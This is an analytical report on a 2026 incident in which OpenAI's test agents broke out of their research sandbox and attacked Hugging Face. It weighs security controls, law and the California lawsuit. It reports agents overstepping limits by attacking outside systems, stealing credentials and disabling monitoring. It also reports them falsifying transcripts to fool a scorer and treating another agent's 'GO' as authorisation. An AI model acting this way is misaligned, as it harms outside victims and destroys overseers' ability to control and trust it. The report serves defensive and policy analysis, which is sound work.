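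A personal-data filter would have caught little, because the agents mostly took credentials, code and test material. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and OpenAI says the attack didn't affect its own customers' data. A filter might have been more useful before the attack. One agent found 14 users' credentials in a public Hugging Face dataset, and a scanner that recognised access keys could have warned those users. But OpenAI says in its timeline that the agent "reconstructed" the credentials, so they may not have been in a format that a scanner would recognise.

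Data residency made no difference, because a stolen credential works from anywhere. One agent also copied part of a private dataset into a public one, where people in any country could read it.

SOC 2 has the most relevant controls, but a SOC 2 report normally covers the systems a vendor's customers use, and this attack started in a research environment. Even an audit that included that environment might have passed OpenAI. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Staff investigated, traced the activity to ExploitGym and decided they didn't need to stop the run. An auditor who sampled that alert would have found an investigation and a recorded decision, which is what the control usually requires.

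The attack fits two of the three routes in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the harm fell far short of 50 deaths or serious injuries, and nobody has reported damage approaching $1 billion. That rules out three of the law's four types of reportable incident.

The fourth type, deceiving the developer to get around controls, is arguable. ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests that provoke deception probably doesn't apply. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained entries the agents had falsified to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. But the cases it found were small trials, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI could argue that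 cheating on a test isn't deceiving the company. A prosecutor could reply that OpenAI set the test and relies on those transcripts to know what its models did. The required link to catastrophic risk is weaker, because METR found no case of the falsified entries serving a larger goal. On balance, the incident probably falls below the threshold, which fits the earlier report that it had triggered none of the law's disclosure rules.

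The law's requirement to publish a safety framework is more promising, since the framework must cover the risks of using models internally. But this requirement could have prevented the attack only if OpenAI had promised a specific safeguard for research tests and kept that promise.

The EU code covers both cyberattacks and loss of control, so a company that followed it well might have prevented the attack. It's less clear that the code applied, because the EU's duties mainly concern models that a company puts on the market. METR attributes about 95% of the agents to the internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* blurs this distinction by describing the internal model as "released", although OpenAI never intended to release it.

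Reporting deadlines would have done little to stop the attack on Hugging Face. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. If that counted as a serious security breach under the EU code, a report would have been due within five days, by 10 July, one day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Under SB 53's usual 15-day deadline, it would have been due by 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

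### Where ordinary security would have helped

OpenAI had three warnings before the attack, and its staff investigated two of them.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A tool flagged scanning of the research network | On-call staff let the test continue |
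| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents controlled Artifactory | They took it offline, fixed the known weaknesses and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | They stopped the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

The logging and alerts worked reasonably well, but the response was too weak. Stopping the run on 27 June might only have delayed the problem, since the flaws and the models would still have been there when testing resumed. But it would at least have given someone time to connect the scanning with what the other team had seen in May.

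Stricter network isolation would probably have prevented the attack. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but Artifactory did, so an agent could reach the internet by breaking into that one service. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this research environment and begun putting high-risk work behind two independent layers of network control.

Tighter access limits helped less than an auditor might expect. OpenAI had given many agents the same Artifactory login, which they used to build the first message board without exploiting any flaw. After the July outage, OpenAI removed the shared login from new work. Within days the agents built another board, using only the permissions they needed to install software.

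Installing updates promptly, one of the five Cyber Essentials controls, would have helped with only part of the incident. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known flaw to take over more of OpenAI's own systems. The Hugging Face attack relied partly on flaws that nobody had reported, so no update existed for them.

For the Claude incidents, a much simpler control might have been enough. Before each run, an engineer could have tried to load an outside web page from the test environment. If the page loaded, the environment wasn't isolated, even if its configuration file specified that it was. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate British government test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions using its internet access. The testers had deliberately given it that access, so an isolation check would not have prevented those actions.

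OpenAI also had better safeguards that it hadn't applied to these tests. In its customer products, a second model can review risky actions, and agents have standing instructions to stay within bounds. In a test after the incident, the instructions and software from those products made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure. OpenAI also says its current monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim warrants the same caution as Verizon's breach figures, because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from its investigation.

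An earlier alert also helps only if someone acts on it. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is probably a more important change than the better monitor, because it makes pausing the default, whereas in June staff needed a reason to stop a test.

In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An audit with an item such as "monitoring enabled" therefore also needs to test whether the agent can turn the monitoring off.

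### Coordination, authority and a real target

None of the five lists has a specific control for agents that organise themselves. Reviewers usually examine one user or one session at a time, and much of what these agents did looked ordinary at that scale. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives the example of installing a package, looking up a credential and sending a request to an outside server. These steps are routine individually but dangerous in sequence. In July, different agents could take different steps of the same attack.

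The group also did things that METR thinks no agent of similar ability could have done alone, even over a long run. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. Someone designing a safeguard on the assumption that each agent pursues only its own task would not anticipate this.

The agents' treatment of authority was just as unfamiliar. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and that its task did not include Hugging Face, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. Security standards have long required approval for risky actions, but they rely on people knowing who is entitled to give it. A suitable control would accept approval only from the user or a named member of staff, not from other agents.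 Among the cloud products, Microsoft's task adherence check comes closest to this by comparing an agent's next action with the user's request.

A few agents called the attack unethical and declined to take part, but METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours beforehand joined quickly. Many had written in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, so explaining the limits more clearly would not have been enough.

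The tasks made matters worse. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its practice programs can't be broken into in the intended way. A human contractor would normally report that a job was impossible and stop, but these agents kept looking for other routes. OpenAI now plans to reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. A company that had written down how a persistent agent might cause harm could have thought of this before July, but the five checklists would have given a compliance officer no reason to.

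The Claude cases add a different problem, because a rule against attacking real systems doesn't help if a model treats every system as part of a simulation. Developers could test for this in a closed environment by planting increasingly strong signs that a target is real, such as customers' messages or a live company's records, and counting how often the model stops. They would need to vary the signs, or the model might only learn to recognise the test.

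Safeguards can also hinder the people repairing the damage. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that filters on some commercial models blocked Hugging Face's investigators from using them to analyse the attack. The filters detected dangerous material but couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The investigators switched to GLM 5.2, a downloadable model, and ran it on their own systems.

### California's lawsuit

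On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws on its first page, and neither is SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. (A breach of SB 53 could in principle count as an "unlawful" practice.)

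The other is the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. California has used it before, to make former lead paint manufacturers help pay for cleaning up old homes. Here the state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness. It also argues that any computer connected to the internet could be next. This claim is based on a model of harm and doesn't depend on a listed type of incident or a number of deaths, so it can cover conduct that SB 53 misses. But the state will have to persuade a judge that the public is in danger when the main victim so far is one company.

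The state alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked other targets, including foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents. Some of the rest may have been minor, but outsiders can't check, and in its complaint the state accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide the details.

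The complaint simplifies at least one point. It says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's public announcement on 16 July prompted OpenAI to ask whether its own data was safe, but OpenAI's monitoring tool started the investigation on 19 July. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials. This account is slightly better for OpenAI, but Hugging Face still noticed the attack first.

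OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Anthropic's incidents support his point that the problem is common, but they are not evidence against the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its own safeguards.

California wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up related profits, and penalize each of the two defendants $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000. If a judge counted each misled customer as a violation, a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion. The court orders could matter more than the penalties, because a judge could require specific safeguards for research tests, while SB 53 lets the company choose them.

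### Assessors, buyers and insurers

The attack also brought outside investigators into AI companies. For METR's investigation, two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. They found things that no questionnaire would have revealed, including the agents' motive and attempts to falsify records.

OpenAI and METR agreed to limit the investigation to seven questions, which excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned repairs, and OpenAI could redact any information that wasn't public. METR could not run the main model involved. It took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. METR saw no sign that the model's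 analysis was deliberately false, but couldn't rule this out. METR also admits that it made some decisions about the report partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

Shortly before agreeing to these terms, METR had called for deeper access in such cases. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigators to be able to rerun the models, interview staff and search the training data. METR's agreement with Anthropic over the Claude incidents comes closer to this, with eight weeks of access and permission to look beyond the period of the incidents.

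Both companies then made longer-term arrangements. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

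These arrangements look more like work on harm models than like new attestations. An assessor who can read transcripts and question engineers may discover a danger that isn't on any list, whereas a SOC 2 auditor mostly checks controls that the company chose. The arrangements could still turn into attestations if vendors start answering "independently assessed: yes" on questionnaires and buyers don't read the reports. The companies also decide which assessors to invite, much as vendors choose their auditors.

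So far, business customers have been given more advice than firm requirements. The Cloud Security Alliance tells companies to monitor sequences of agent behaviour instead of single actions. That advice follows directly from how the attack happened, but it is hard to turn into a checklist item because each buyer has to decide which sequences are dangerous for its business. A furniture shop would worry about an agent that changes a customer's bank details and then issues a refund, while a hospital would worry about one that searches patient files and then opens an outside connection.

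Insurers had begun to respond to AI before July. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, had introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Under such an exclusion, a claim fails if the loss fits the definition, however careful the company was. The start-up AIUC instead tied insurance for AI agents to its own standard, which includes tests for unsafe tool calls. An insurer that pays for agents' mistakes has a reason to find out how they happen, as card companies did once they had to pay for fraud. But insurers set prices from past claims, and few claims so far involve groups of agents attacking a stranger's servers.

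Without waiting for those claims, a buyer or insurer could ask the vendor to give an agent an impossible task in a closed copy of its system, with a tempting route outside the agent's authority, and time how long staff take to notice and stop it.
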